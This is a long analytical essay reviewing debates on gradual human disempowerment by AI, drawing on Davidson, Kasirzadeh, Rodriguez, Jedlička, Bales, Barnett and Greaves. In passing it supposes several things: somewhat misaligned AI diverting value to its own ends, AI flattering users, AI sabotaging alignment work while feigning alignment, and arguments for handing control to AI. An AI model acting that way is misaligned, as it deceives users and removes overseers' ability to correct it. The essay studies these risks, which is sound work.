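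Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture, so they would still control what shaped their preferences. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf asked why people already produce clickbait. The owners of a future clickbait company would be shareholders seeking a return, and they might never consider how the company affected its readers or themselves.

One participant compared this to the court of Louis XVI, where people read Voltaire although he was hostile to aristocratic privilege. The courtiers might have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered them, but there weren't any. AI could make witty writing cheap to produce. Suppose groups that favour human control pay for 1% of all AI-written content, and groups that favour AI control pay for the other 99%. Both might produce material about as engaging as possible, and then people would choose the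 message they liked better.

This is a good reply to the worry that AI would win by volume, but it assumes that people can find the 1% and that they would prefer the message that protects them. Whether they can find it depends on who runs the platforms. And rulers could just as easily prefer a flattering message, such as that handing power to AI shows how enlightened they are. One of the paper's authors named almost exactly this as the most worrying possibility, that the winning ideas will be those in favor of giving AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. The author found this more worrying than a failure to provide a basic income.

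Davidson accepts that ordinary economic competition could move culture in this direction even if people kept their money. He thinks this is best understood as competitive pressure to hand over control to misaligned AI, and he agrees that people would be in serious trouble if the AI were misaligned enough.

Another commenter expected that, with so many options, any given oligarch would find some replacement for humanity that they preferred to letting present-day humans go on using up resources. One might like a simulation that replays people's greatest achievements and best days, and another might make everyone upload their minds to save money and prevent suffering. Davidson replied that keeping all living people alive would be very cheap, even if each of them could have eight children, though stricter limits would be necessary later. Humanity would end this way only if every oligarch came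 to prefer a replacement, including those who had wanted to go on living as they were.

### Davidson's strongest version

After making his objections, Davidson tries to build the best case he can for the other side. He leaves out any stage where a small elite holds all the power, because he thinks such an elite would be hard to dislodge. His scenario starts with about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading companies' models for particular customers.

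In the story in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. It sometimes pursues its own preferences when it can get away with it. Using it still brings a large competitive advantage, so people use it and look for beliefs that justify doing so. The story then runs roughly as follows.

1. People decide that it is fine for AI to spend some resources on its own ends. If an AI wants to make paperclips, they ask, who are they to judge?
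2. Enthusiasm for AI rights and for replacing humanity spreads, along with a professed lack of interest in anything more than 20 years away.
3. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. Companies sell them this, and some stop offering truthful AI on awkward subjects.
4. Governments adopt similar beliefs, because they need to deploy AI to compete and want to feel that they are being reasonable.
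5. People who see the problem use less AI and found fewer AI companies, so their share of resources shrinks. Those who do join in tend to change their beliefs to match.

In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent AI that gives them a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99% of the value to its own purposes. Some people see this happening, but the rest deny it, or deny that it is bad, and treat warnings as an attack on their status.

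Davidson gives several reasons why the elite might not stop this. The elite would consist of hundreds of company leaders, officials and owners, many of whom would distrust one another too much to accept even a good deal. They also wouldn't expect to die, so they would have little selfish reason to make sacrifices.

They might also be unable to check one another's AI. Before trusting a promise made by another country's AI, a country would want its own AI to inspect that AI's training data and code. The other country would refuse because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets. Each AI would need to be checked before it could check the other. One of the paper's authors added that there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation.

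The story ends with AI holding nearly all influence and humanity's long-term prospects wasted, but with people still alive. Davidson finds it harder to believe that everyone would die, because people would see it coming and try hard to cooperate. He can imagine that outcome after many more decades of cultural change, if countries came to regard their AI systems as superior beings whose survival was worth the risk.

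Davidson also considers a version in which AI is fully aligned. Companies could offer only flattering AI because truthful AI made them look bad, and could deceive themselves about this so thoroughly that even their own staff had no truthful AI. A few clear-sighted people could still invest well and keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share might be less than 1%, and they could be outvoted on how humanity should use the stars. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected, but he concludes that it isn't a very large threat. Employees would have strong reasons to want the truth, and AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, which might make it truthful elsewhere too.

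Even with misaligned AI, he doubts that culture would change as much as the story requires. Radical change often happens because an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. One of the paper's authors replied that older people usually lose influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch. The author also compared a growing population of AI systems to mass immigration, which can change a culture while all the earlier residents are still alive.

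Davidson also expects power to be more concentrated than it is in his story. But several of the reasons he gives for failure depend on hundreds of people being involved. If only a dozen were in charge, they would find it much easier to agree, and his original objection would apply again.

### Would partial misalignment last?

Davidson's story depends on AI remaining slightly misaligned for years. If AI were badly misaligned and sought power, the danger would be an ordinary takeover. He thinks the process would mostly stop if AI were very well aligned.

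He argues that the middle position may be unstable. People could set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. If the systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, they could build better-aligned successors, which would make more progress.

Alternatively, the systems might be too misaligned to make much progress. If they were sabotaging the work and pretending to be aligned, people would again be facing a takeover. But they might only be trying to get good ratings for their work, in which case they wouldn't try to stop people from improving their oversight. Davidson thinks people would probably either notice and fix the problem or accidentally build a system that did seek power, and either outcome would end the slight misalignment.

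He allows for exceptions. Working out what a person would want after careful reflection could stay difficult, and could get harder as AI became more intelligent and its work more complicated. Some people who share Kulveit's outlook also expect alignment to improve gradually, with no moment at which humans can safely stop supervising. AI could seem perfectly aligned and show its faults only over much longer periods. Commercial pressure might also produce systems that were excellent at profitable work but poor at studying slow institutional problems. Another participant replied that gradual progress might still take only months or a few years.

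In reply to Davidson, a coauthor of the paper said their "true objection" was that safe AI may perform much worse than unsafe AI. In that case, even if someone discovered how to align AI, competition would prevent people from using the discovery. Millions of AI researchers could tell a company exactly how to make its systems safe, and the company might still decide that doing so would leave it unable to compete.

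A participant in the exchange with Greenblatt gave a similar example. An aligned AI tells its users that it can build a successor that will make them win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The users accept. If they did this repeatedly and the risks were independent, the probability that every successor was aligned would fall below half after seven and to about 12% after twenty.

This is a stronger reply than the claim that alignment is hard to understand, because more research doesn't necessarily answer it. Research could make safety less of a burden, but people would still be tempted to avoid whatever burden remained. The users in the example also knew the odds, so better advice wouldn't have saved them, but an agreement with their rivals not to take such risks might have.

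### Does better AI make agreement easier?

One of the paper's authors has said that, for them, the deciding empirical question is whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. The author was unsure, and imagined several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to make an irreversible threat. A state with less sophisticated diplomats might refuse any complicated deal to share power, for fear of eventually losing out.

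Davidson expects agreement to be fairly easy because few parties would have to take part and AI could help them negotiate. He thinks they would very likely be in an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated than if both did. When the dilemma is repeated, each can punish the other for cheating, so both can do better by cooperating.

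Whether cheating on an agreement is worthwhile depends on what the cheat could gain and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose two powers agree to limit their AI, and each values a lasting agreement at 3 and an open race at 1. If one cheats and isn't caught, it gains a lead worth 5. If it is caught, both race. If the chance of being caught is d, cheating is worth 5(1 − d) + d on average, or 5 − 4d. This is less than the 3 from a lasting agreement when d is above 50%.

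Now suppose better AI makes an undetected lead worth 50. Cheating is then worth 50 − 49d, and the agreement holds only if d is above about 96%. So AI could make cheating easier to detect and still make agreements harder to keep. Davidson could reply that a leader who already has everything money can buy wouldn't value a lead ten times as much. That is plausible for selfish leaders but less so for leaders who fear what a rival would do with the lead.

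However, even a complete failure to agree wouldn't by itself disempower everyone. If one power won the race and its leaders still commanded their AI, the result would be power concentration. The defenders also have to show that competing well requires people to give up command.

The participant who described the 90% successor offered a simple model of this. Two teams of humans and AI compete, and whichever has more power at the end of a week survives. Team A's humans ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's humans ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. The participant predicted that team A would survive but its humans would no longer be in power.

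Greenblatt thought this was a reasonable kind of model but asked why only one team could survive. If both can, team B may end up somewhat poorer than team A but still have humans in charge. The model also depends on team B's condition being a large disadvantage. If the AI is aligned, the humans can let it act freely all week and ask for control back at the end, as Davidson's rulers do in their bunker. The condition is a large disadvantage only if verifying the AI's loyalty is slow or difficult. The participant expected reliable verification to take an extreme amount of time and effort, even for AI that turned out to be aligned.

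The author who wrote about AI diplomats also compared people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely look after their interests. Other humans work only for their own growth and security, and they get richer because nothing constrains them. The representatives slowly become a small, powerless group. Eventually even the monkeys who own index funds have to sell the forest, then spend what they have left on rent. The author welcomed objections to the comparison.

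The comparison fails most clearly if every AI system works for somebody, because then the city has no independent humans in it. Like the model with two teams, it holds only if some AI systems answer to nobody and can outgrow those that do. Such systems could come from giving AIs rights, from governments that put their AI beyond anyone's command, or from people who accepted a 90% chance because their rivals had.

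Davidson thinks people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins, and can leave much of the work on it until then. One of the paper's authors replied that the AI arms race is already doing damage every day and that they don't expect it to stop. The race is good evidence that companies and states find it hard to agree with current AI. But the people running them are still competing to hold power, so the race is not yet evidence that any of them would give up power to win.

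## Accumulated damage that ends in collapse

Owners and rulers need working electricity grids, banks and courts as much as anyone else does. If these failed everywhere at once, the owners could lose their power without any AI system taking it from them. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an ending of this kind in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025). She includes an event that turns a slow decline into a disaster, a step that Kulveit and colleagues mostly leave out.

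### How small harms could add up

Most writers on AI risk expect what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys humanity or its prospects. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller AI harms gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until some event triggers a collapse from which society can't recover. No single AI system has to be superintelligent or especially dangerous. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but add up to a significant total. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, draws on the distinction to argue that many people in the AI safety debate have too narrow an idea of how an existential threat could arise.

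Kasirzadeh gives no equations and hopes that others will build simulations. A very simple model shows how the mechanism could work. Suppose AI harms add a fixed amount of damage to a society each year, in arbitrary units. The society can repair 20% of its outstanding damage each year, but every unit of damage lowers that rate by one percentage point, because distrust and broken institutions make repairs harder. A society with D units of damage therefore repairs this much in a year:

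repairs = (0.20 − 0.01D) × D

Damage settles at the level where repairs keep up with new harm. But if a shock pushes damage above a tipping point, new harm outpaces repairs until repairs stop altogether.

| New harm each year | Level where damage settles | Tipping point | Shock needed to cause collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5 | 15 | More than 10 |
| 0.96 | 8 | 12 | More than 4 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 11 | More than 2 |

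Between the top and bottom rows, yearly harm rises by about a third and the shock needed to cause collapse falls by four fifths. Above 1 unit of harm a year, the society collapses without any shock. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Kasirzadeh's pattern, in which conditions get only a little worse each year and a modest disturbance eventually does enormous damage.

The model assumes that damage only ever weakens the response to damage, and that a society that has stopped repairing itself never starts again. Both assumptions are open to dispute.

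### The perfect storm

Chin complains that people who warn of catastrophic AI risk rarely set out concrete steps from today's systems to a disaster. Kasirzadeh does set out some, in a thought experiment she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". It takes place in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do. The letters of MISTER stand for the harms that have built up by then:

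- Manipulation: personalised propaganda and fake video have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can't tell genuine documents and messages from fakes.
- Surveillance and the erosion of trust: democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves.
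- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.
- Rights infringement: AI systems profile people in discriminatory ways and leave them little chance to challenge the results.

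An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents triggers the collapse, and billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets crash, and people protest and riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Once-minor faults in AI systems now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

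The accumulated harms explain why a society might handle this attack badly. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and most had it back within two days. Engineers in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario might face repeated attacks, forged instructions and neighbours who refuse to lend equipment. But she doesn't explain why the grids would stay down for months or years. Her scenario would be more convincing if the attackers destroyed large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace.

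She also gives no death toll. The laboratories' pathogens are probably the most lethal item on her list, but nobody releases them in the final sequence. She concludes that recovery would be extremely difficult and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility. This is weaker than her hypothesis, which is that the collapse is unrecoverable. She later mentions a weaker version, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that needn't be existential, and the scenario supports that version much better.

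It is also unclear how much of this disaster gradual disempowerment would cause. Criminals, companies and governments inflict most of the listed harms on other people using AI, and the people of 2040 still have enough influence to fight wars. Lost influence could make the decline worse, because a government that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to repair the damage.

### Could people rebuild?

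Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could become global, but it does little to show that the collapse would be permanent, since most of those economies were growing again within a year or two.

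A global collapse, however, would leave nobody outside it to help. A Happier World, a video channel, gives two examples of recovery in its summary of a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill. The atomic bomb damaged or destroyed about 90% of Hiroshima's buildings, but the city had the rest of Japan to draw on. Some trains were running within days, and the city regained its population within a decade. Rome, whose empire collapsed around it, took about 1,400 years to regain its population.

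Luisa Rodriguez has studied whether a global collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She defines a collapse as the loss of nearly all of the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government for more than six months. She considers three disasters that might cause one.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
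|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure and a severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure and a temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

If half of humanity died, she expects the survivors to fight over the supplies left in shops and warehouses. Those supplies could keep a smaller number of people alive for one to ten years, long enough to learn to farm, hunt or fish. Several tens of millions could then live this way indefinitely. She thinks the population would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not.

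The main reason is that survivors would live in many separate places. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but Rodriguez doubts that a group that large would have a 99% chance of dying out.

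As she acknowledges, the calculation depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent. If there were a 5% chance that one cause would kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Droughts, failed harvests and the blackouts in Kasirzadeh's scenario wouldn't reach everyone, but an engineered pathogen might. So anyone arguing that this route ends in extinction has to appeal to the private laboratories again, and explain why isolated groups would catch the disease too.

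Rodriguez's estimates also describe people as they are now. She notes that over 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they didn't know how the local Inuit hunted. She expects today's population to do better, partly because one to two billion people are probably subsistence farmers. After decades of automation, far fewer people might be able to grow food without machines.

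These estimates of extinction leave out the chance that people would survive without recovering, and instead stagnate for centuries, suffer a second catastrophe or end up in a permanent dystopia. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that survivors could recover without reproducing today's institutions or technology. Florian Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse* divides the path from early human societies to the modern world into three stages, in which people take up farming or herding, build a pre-industrial society, and then industrialise. Survivors who could still farm would already have completed the first stage.

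If 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would inherit machines, buildings and libraries. A Happier World expects them to industrialise again, though it could take centuries. Its main worry is that a rebuilding society would probably need coal before it could make solar panels, and people are rapidly using up the deposits that are easy to reach.

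People can also prepare for collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models collapse and recovery with one number for how much of a civilisation survives and another for how long it takes to start rebuilding. Stores of practical knowledge and seed banks could improve both. The seed vault in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, holds more than a million samples.

A collapse might reverse gradual disempowerment. Data centres need electricity, so if the grids stayed down, anyone who wanted to farm or defend land would need human workers and soldiers again, and those people could refuse. This wouldn't happen if automated industry kept running on its own power stations, but then civilisation would have collapsed only for humans, which isn't what Kasirzadeh describes.

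Regaining leverage wouldn't guarantee a good future. Haydn Belfield, a researcher who wrote a chapter on recovery for the book *How Worlds Collapse*, commented on the video that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He thought it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse for humanity's progress than today's. Even if industry returned, a lasting tyranny among the survivors' descendants could permanently limit humanity's potential.

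### People who resist

The model above assumed that damage makes a society worse at repairing itself. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in August 2026 that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both make a similar assumption. He says all the feedback in their accounts increases the risk, and they leave out feedback that would limit it. In his view, people who are losing their jobs and freedoms would notice, interpret what was happening and organise against it.

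The outcome depends on whether damage slows repair or speeds it up. If each unit of damage raised the repair rate by one percentage point instead of lowering it, a society with 0.99 units of new harm a year would settle at about 4 units of damage and recover from any shock.

Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance today. Activists have gone on hunger strike to stop the development of advanced AI, saboteurs have tried to poison the data that AI systems learn from, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

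Jedlička also expects some people to defend AI. Workers and firms that depended on it could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc, and people might become attached to AI companions. In one study he cites, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while separated from their mothers. Other people resent anything that restricts their choices and would resist more strongly as AI did more to guide their lives. He thinks these groups could come into open conflict.

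Jedlička somewhat overstates his charge. Kasirzadeh draws the growth of damage as a zigzag because she expects partial recoveries, and she mentions feedback that contains a problem until it crosses a threshold. But he is right that protest never makes anything better in her scenario. When citizens resist surveillance, the government watches them more closely, and the riots after the blackout deepen the crisis.

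Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated security forces could suppress resistance. Jedlička objects that they treat this only in passing, but his own examples partly support them. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed writers. If resistance works mainly while employers and governments need people, it has to succeed early.

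Jedlička also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be global, because countries differ so much. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, which could help it absorb job losses. The Chinese Communist Party controls China's economy tightly and could restrict how firms use AI. The United States relies more on voluntary measures. Competition might reduce these differences, as in Critch's story about automated banks, where countries with strict rules either relax them or lose importance.

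Even temporary differences between countries could help people survive a collapse. A country that had automated less would still have farmers, and engineers who could run a power grid by hand. The split into two rival blocs in Kasirzadeh's scenario could also help. She counts it among the harms, but if each bloc ran its own technology, it would be harder for one attack to disable both.

These are good reasons to expect a more uneven and possibly more violent path than either account describes, but they don't rule out a catastrophic end. Jedlička says that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. He also allows that disempowerment could proceed for a long time much as Kulveit and colleagues expect before unrest suddenly interrupted it. He warns against relying on societies to correct their mistakes in time, as earlier ones usually did, because no earlier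 society faced machines more intelligent than its members. He doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed.

### A disaster caused by expectation

People can also react to an AI system that doesn't exist yet. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks expectations about AI could be similarly powerful. He uses "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by expecting a technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive and transforms society. The reaction must be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, and ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't count.

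Such an upheaval could prevent the outcome people feared. Governments might halt AI development under public pressure, which would make the prediction of a technological singularity self-defeating. The upheaval could also fail, and the technology would advance anyway. Jedlička thinks revolutions and international conflict are also possible, and that their timing would be very hard to predict.

He doesn't present the social singularity as an existential catastrophe, but it could easily produce the trigger that Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires. People convinced that AI was about to kill everyone might sabotage the power lines to data centres, which also supply hospitals and water pumps. A government that expected to be defenceless once its rival had better AI might fight while it still could. Either disaster could happen before AI was capable of replacing workers or soldiers, as long as many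 people believed that such AI was coming.

People who could start a war or bring down a government would still have plenty of influence. A disaster they caused would be a risk of AI, but it would be odd to attribute it to gradual disempowerment, since it would happen because people acted before they lost their power. As with any other collapse, most of the evidence suggests that some people would survive and eventually rebuild, unless the fighting released something that could reach every group of survivors.

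## A future in which everyone lives but nobody steers

People could keep their food, their climate and their power grids and still lose the ability to decide civilisation's future. Some defenders of the final step, from disempowerment to catastrophe, argue that this loss would itself be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, however comfortably people lived.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on this reply when they call relative disempowerment in the economy "an enormous loss of human potential". They call it a loss because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards ends it chose.

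In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes losing our potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. One of his examples is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with "little or no value". A comfortable future less obviously belongs in this category. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's post about the paper imagined people living like housecats, among much more powerful creatures who did incomprehensible things but mostly looked after them. The commenter thought this would be okayish, and that even this would be hard to achieve.

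### The argument in premises

Kulveit and colleagues don't set the argument out formally, but it seems to need three premises.

1. Humanity permanently loses the ability to direct its future.
2. Whatever directs the future instead produces much less value than people could have produced.
3. Humanity's potential counts as lost when others decide how it is used.

If humans lose control permanently, and humanity's potential depends on who decides, the outcome counts as an existential catastrophe by definition. But the definition doesn't show that the outcome is bad. AI systems might use the future very well, and people might then welcome the outcome. The reason to fear it is the further claim that AI systems would produce much less value than humans would.

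So the reply does link losing influence to catastrophe, but only by defining the loss of influence as the catastrophe. Critics can accept this definition and still dispute how long the loss would last and how much would be lost.

Nobody could confirm at the time that the loss of control was permanent. Greaves (2023) makes this point in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* about a totalitarian takeover, which might look permanent but turn out to be short-lived. The loss might also be reversible because, although people without leverage couldn't force AI systems to return control, systems kind enough to keep everyone comfortable might return it if asked.

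### Losing power without being harmed

Bales distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower humanity. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people lose the capacity to build good lives, with enough food, shelter, friendship and meaningful activity. Disenfranchisement means humanity as a whole loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

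People could lose control of the future without being incapacitated. In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The AI systems leave Earth alone because they care about people a little, or because people have weapons that would make an attack too risky. People can still build good lives, so they aren't incapacitated, but nearly everything civilisation does is outside their control.

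Bales mostly sets aside how bad each kind of disempowerment would be, and he leaves this example open. Some people might deny that it involves disempowerment, since humanity can still create a flourishing civilisation. He thinks it is hard to say whether it counts as disempowerment without first deciding whether it is undesirable.

Having power over people doesn't always harm them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent to this, and the coach does it for their benefit, so it would be odd to say the coach disempowers them. Losing control can even be good, if the person who loses it is a cruel dictator.

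Some philosophers think illegitimate power is objectionable even if nobody uses it. A slave with a kind master is still at the master's mercy. Bales notes that the philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied this idea to AI, arguing that people should want to avoid being at an AI's mercy even if it never exercises its control. This gives defenders a reason to object to the housecat future without showing that anyone's daily life is worse. But it doesn't show that the loss is comparable to extinction. Many people have lived under rulers they couldn't remove, and few of us would say this was as bad as if they had never lived.

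### Could someone else make better use of the future?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial standpoint. He compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost relative power because of the Industrial Revolution. Most people don't regret this. The economy was growing, so individual aristocrats didn't have to become worse off, and most other people gained.

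Beren Millidge used the same history to warn that humans could lose their share of wealth. Barnett is more interested in who gained. He thinks AI systems may be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. He thinks they should be free to pursue their own goals peacefully and lawfully, as people let their children do when they grow up. If what matters is satisfying preferences, whoever has them, favouring biological minds over silicon ones seems arbitrary. Barnett finds it much more plausible to distinguish between sentient and non-sentient minds.

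The usual definitions of existential catastrophe give him some support. Nick Bostrom's 2012 version, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, concerns the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would presumably include AI systems built on Earth. In the same post, Ord is quoted as saying that he focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If people create new moral agents, he says, "humanity" in his definition should include them.

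Greaves similarly thinks that replacing humans with AI needn't be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the AI is intelligent and sentient. Even AI that felt nothing could avoid a catastrophe by creating large numbers of other beings who lived well.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks losing human control is catastrophic by definition. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy devoted to "human-irrelevant goals", but a goal can be irrelevant to humans and still be worthwhile. To show that losing control is catastrophic under Ord's definition, they would also have to argue that the AI systems in charge weren't moral agents, or that those systems would be stuck with a bad future too.

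Barnett's comparison has a weakness too. Commoners could clearly suffer and enjoy themselves, but it is unknown whether AI systems will be able to. If they can't, an economy run for their sake benefits nobody. Bostrom has described a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it as a "Disneyland with no children". In the comfortable future, humans would still be there to enjoy a small share of the wealth.

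Bales imagines a mixed society in which AI systems have moral status and exert most of the influence because there are so many of them. He says that once such a society existed, this division of influence might be just, but that it doesn't follow that people should want to create the society. Unlike commoners, who were already alive and had a claim to better treatment, AI systems that nobody has built yet don't obviously have a claim to be built.

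Another participant asked Barnett how humans would protect themselves. Barnett replied that people could use their land, businesses and investments to trade with AI systems, much as retirees live without wages. He also made a version of Tyler Cowen's argument that the law protects individuals whom everyone else could easily overpower. The other participant asked whether chimpanzees could have established a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat.

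The chimpanzee example gives good reason to doubt that the comfort would last. People support laws against murder partly because those laws protect them too, and AI systems might not have that reason to support laws that protect humans. But if people became poor or died as a result, that would be a different ending from the one Barnett's moral argument addresses, in which the protections hold.

### How much would be lost?

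A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. Suppose people direct a share s of all resources, and AI systems produce v times as much value from the rest as people would have. If value grows in proportion to resources, then compared with a future that people direct entirely, the result is worth

s + (1 − s)v

If people direct 1% of resources and AI systems produce nothing of value with the rest, 99% of the value is lost. If AI systems do half as well as people would have, about half is lost. If they do 20% better, the future is worth about 20% more than under human direction. Once the human share is small, the value of the future depends almost entirely on v, how well AI systems use resources compared with people, and neither Barnett nor Kulveit and colleagues have a way to measure it.

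The formula also assumes that more resources always produce proportionally more value. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so in Bales's example people would keep less than a hundred-billionth of them. If each star could support a good civilisation and value adds up, this is almost a total loss unless the AI systems create something worthwhile. But if one planet is enough for most of what makes a civilisation valuable, people who keep Earth have lost rather little. Bales asks whether morality is "insatiable", meaning that it requires vast resources whenever they are available.

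Ethical theories differ on this. Greaves notes that early extinction looks enormously bad if we add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but that the implications of "person-affecting" theories are less clear. On these theories, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. They seem to give even less reason to worry about comfortable disempowerment than about extinction, because the people on Earth are doing well and the outcome isn't worse for the people who would have lived around other stars, since they never exist.

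A defender could reply that self-government matters apart from its effects on welfare, and Greaves allows that a large enough loss of such value could in principle count as an existential catastrophe. This leaves open whether self-government is valuable enough for its loss to qualify. Kulveit and colleagues themselves point out that many cultures would have found the modern Western view of individuality and freedom as central to a good life wrong or incomprehensible. The view may still be right, but this disagreement makes it less obvious that comfortable disempowerment would be bad.

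Kulveit and colleagues are also less worried about relative disempowerment in culture, which they call "not obviously bad in and of itself". People would have less influence over culture than they do now, and AI systems would produce most of the entertainment and educational material, but still mainly for people. The danger is that people would be less able to correct harmful trends, such as the spread of damaging ideologies. In the economic case, by contrast, nearly all the output has stopped serving people. This suggests that they care a lot about what people get, and value control partly because it helps people get it.

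### Giving up control on purpose

If control is valuable mainly as protection, people might do better by giving some of it up. Tom Davidson complains that the paper seems to assume throughout that handing decisions to AI is bad. He says that humans are selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better on every count. He argues that handing over decisions could even increase people's effective control, because they would be more likely to get the results they wanted. He thinks that not handing them over could be a grave mistake, and compares human decision-making in an AI-run state to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

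Assessing his argument requires deciding what to compare the handover with. Suppose the best future people could achieve is worth 100, but they would probably achieve only 30 if they stayed in charge, while aligned AI would achieve 60. The handover is then a loss of 40 compared with the best future people could achieve, but a gain of 30 over the one they would probably achieve.

Greaves suggests that, on the best understanding of "potential", losing it is equivalent to losing expected value, the probability-weighted average of the value of possible outcomes. If so, Davidson's handover would be a large improvement, even though defining existential catastrophe by lost potential might seem to favour the first comparison. Greaves also discusses the term "existential eucatastrophe", for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. A successful handover could conceivably be one, in which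 case the serious mistake would be to refuse it.

People can also delegate and still steer. A taxi passenger who can change the destination still controls the journey. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post contrasted gaining prosthetic legs with being carried in a sedan chair. They thought the right kind of AI would be like the legs, an extension of its user, and that relying on it wouldn't disempower anyone. If people can take decisions back whenever they like, much of what Davidson recommends leaves them in charge.

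But people might gradually stop wanting to take decisions back, especially if AI systems were shaping their beliefs and preferences. Bales thinks this raises issues similar to disenfranchisement, though he doesn't call it that. A population might always approve of its AI advisers because they serve its preferences, or because its preferences have adapted to whatever they provide.

An irrevocable handover is harder to defend. If the governments of 1800 had permanently handed power to machines that faithfully carried out their wishes, later generations might never have been able to abolish slavery, which was then legal in much of the world. Davidson could reply that the machines should have done what people would want after careful reflection, which might have ended slavery sooner. But somebody would have had to decide what counts as careful reflection, and nobody could have corrected that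 decision if it was wrong.

Davidson raises a further difficulty when he tries to defend the gradual disempowerment account. People might hope that humanity will work out together what a good future looks like. AI systems could simulate that discussion and carry out its conclusions, but most of the value might be missing if it matters that real people take part. This is probably the best reason to think that a future could be well run, and even match what people would have chosen, yet still waste much of humanity's potential.

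### Whose potential?

In another comment on Mowshowitz's post, a reader took almost the opposite view. He or she argued that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled if a random billionaire took over the Earth and killed nearly everyone who didn't share his ideology, as long as AI systems still took orders and the billionaire went on to have a very rich life. On this view, "potential" doesn't depend on the survivors' values. The reader also thought that the concept of existential risk would be unworkable unless it was limited to outcomes against everyone's interests.

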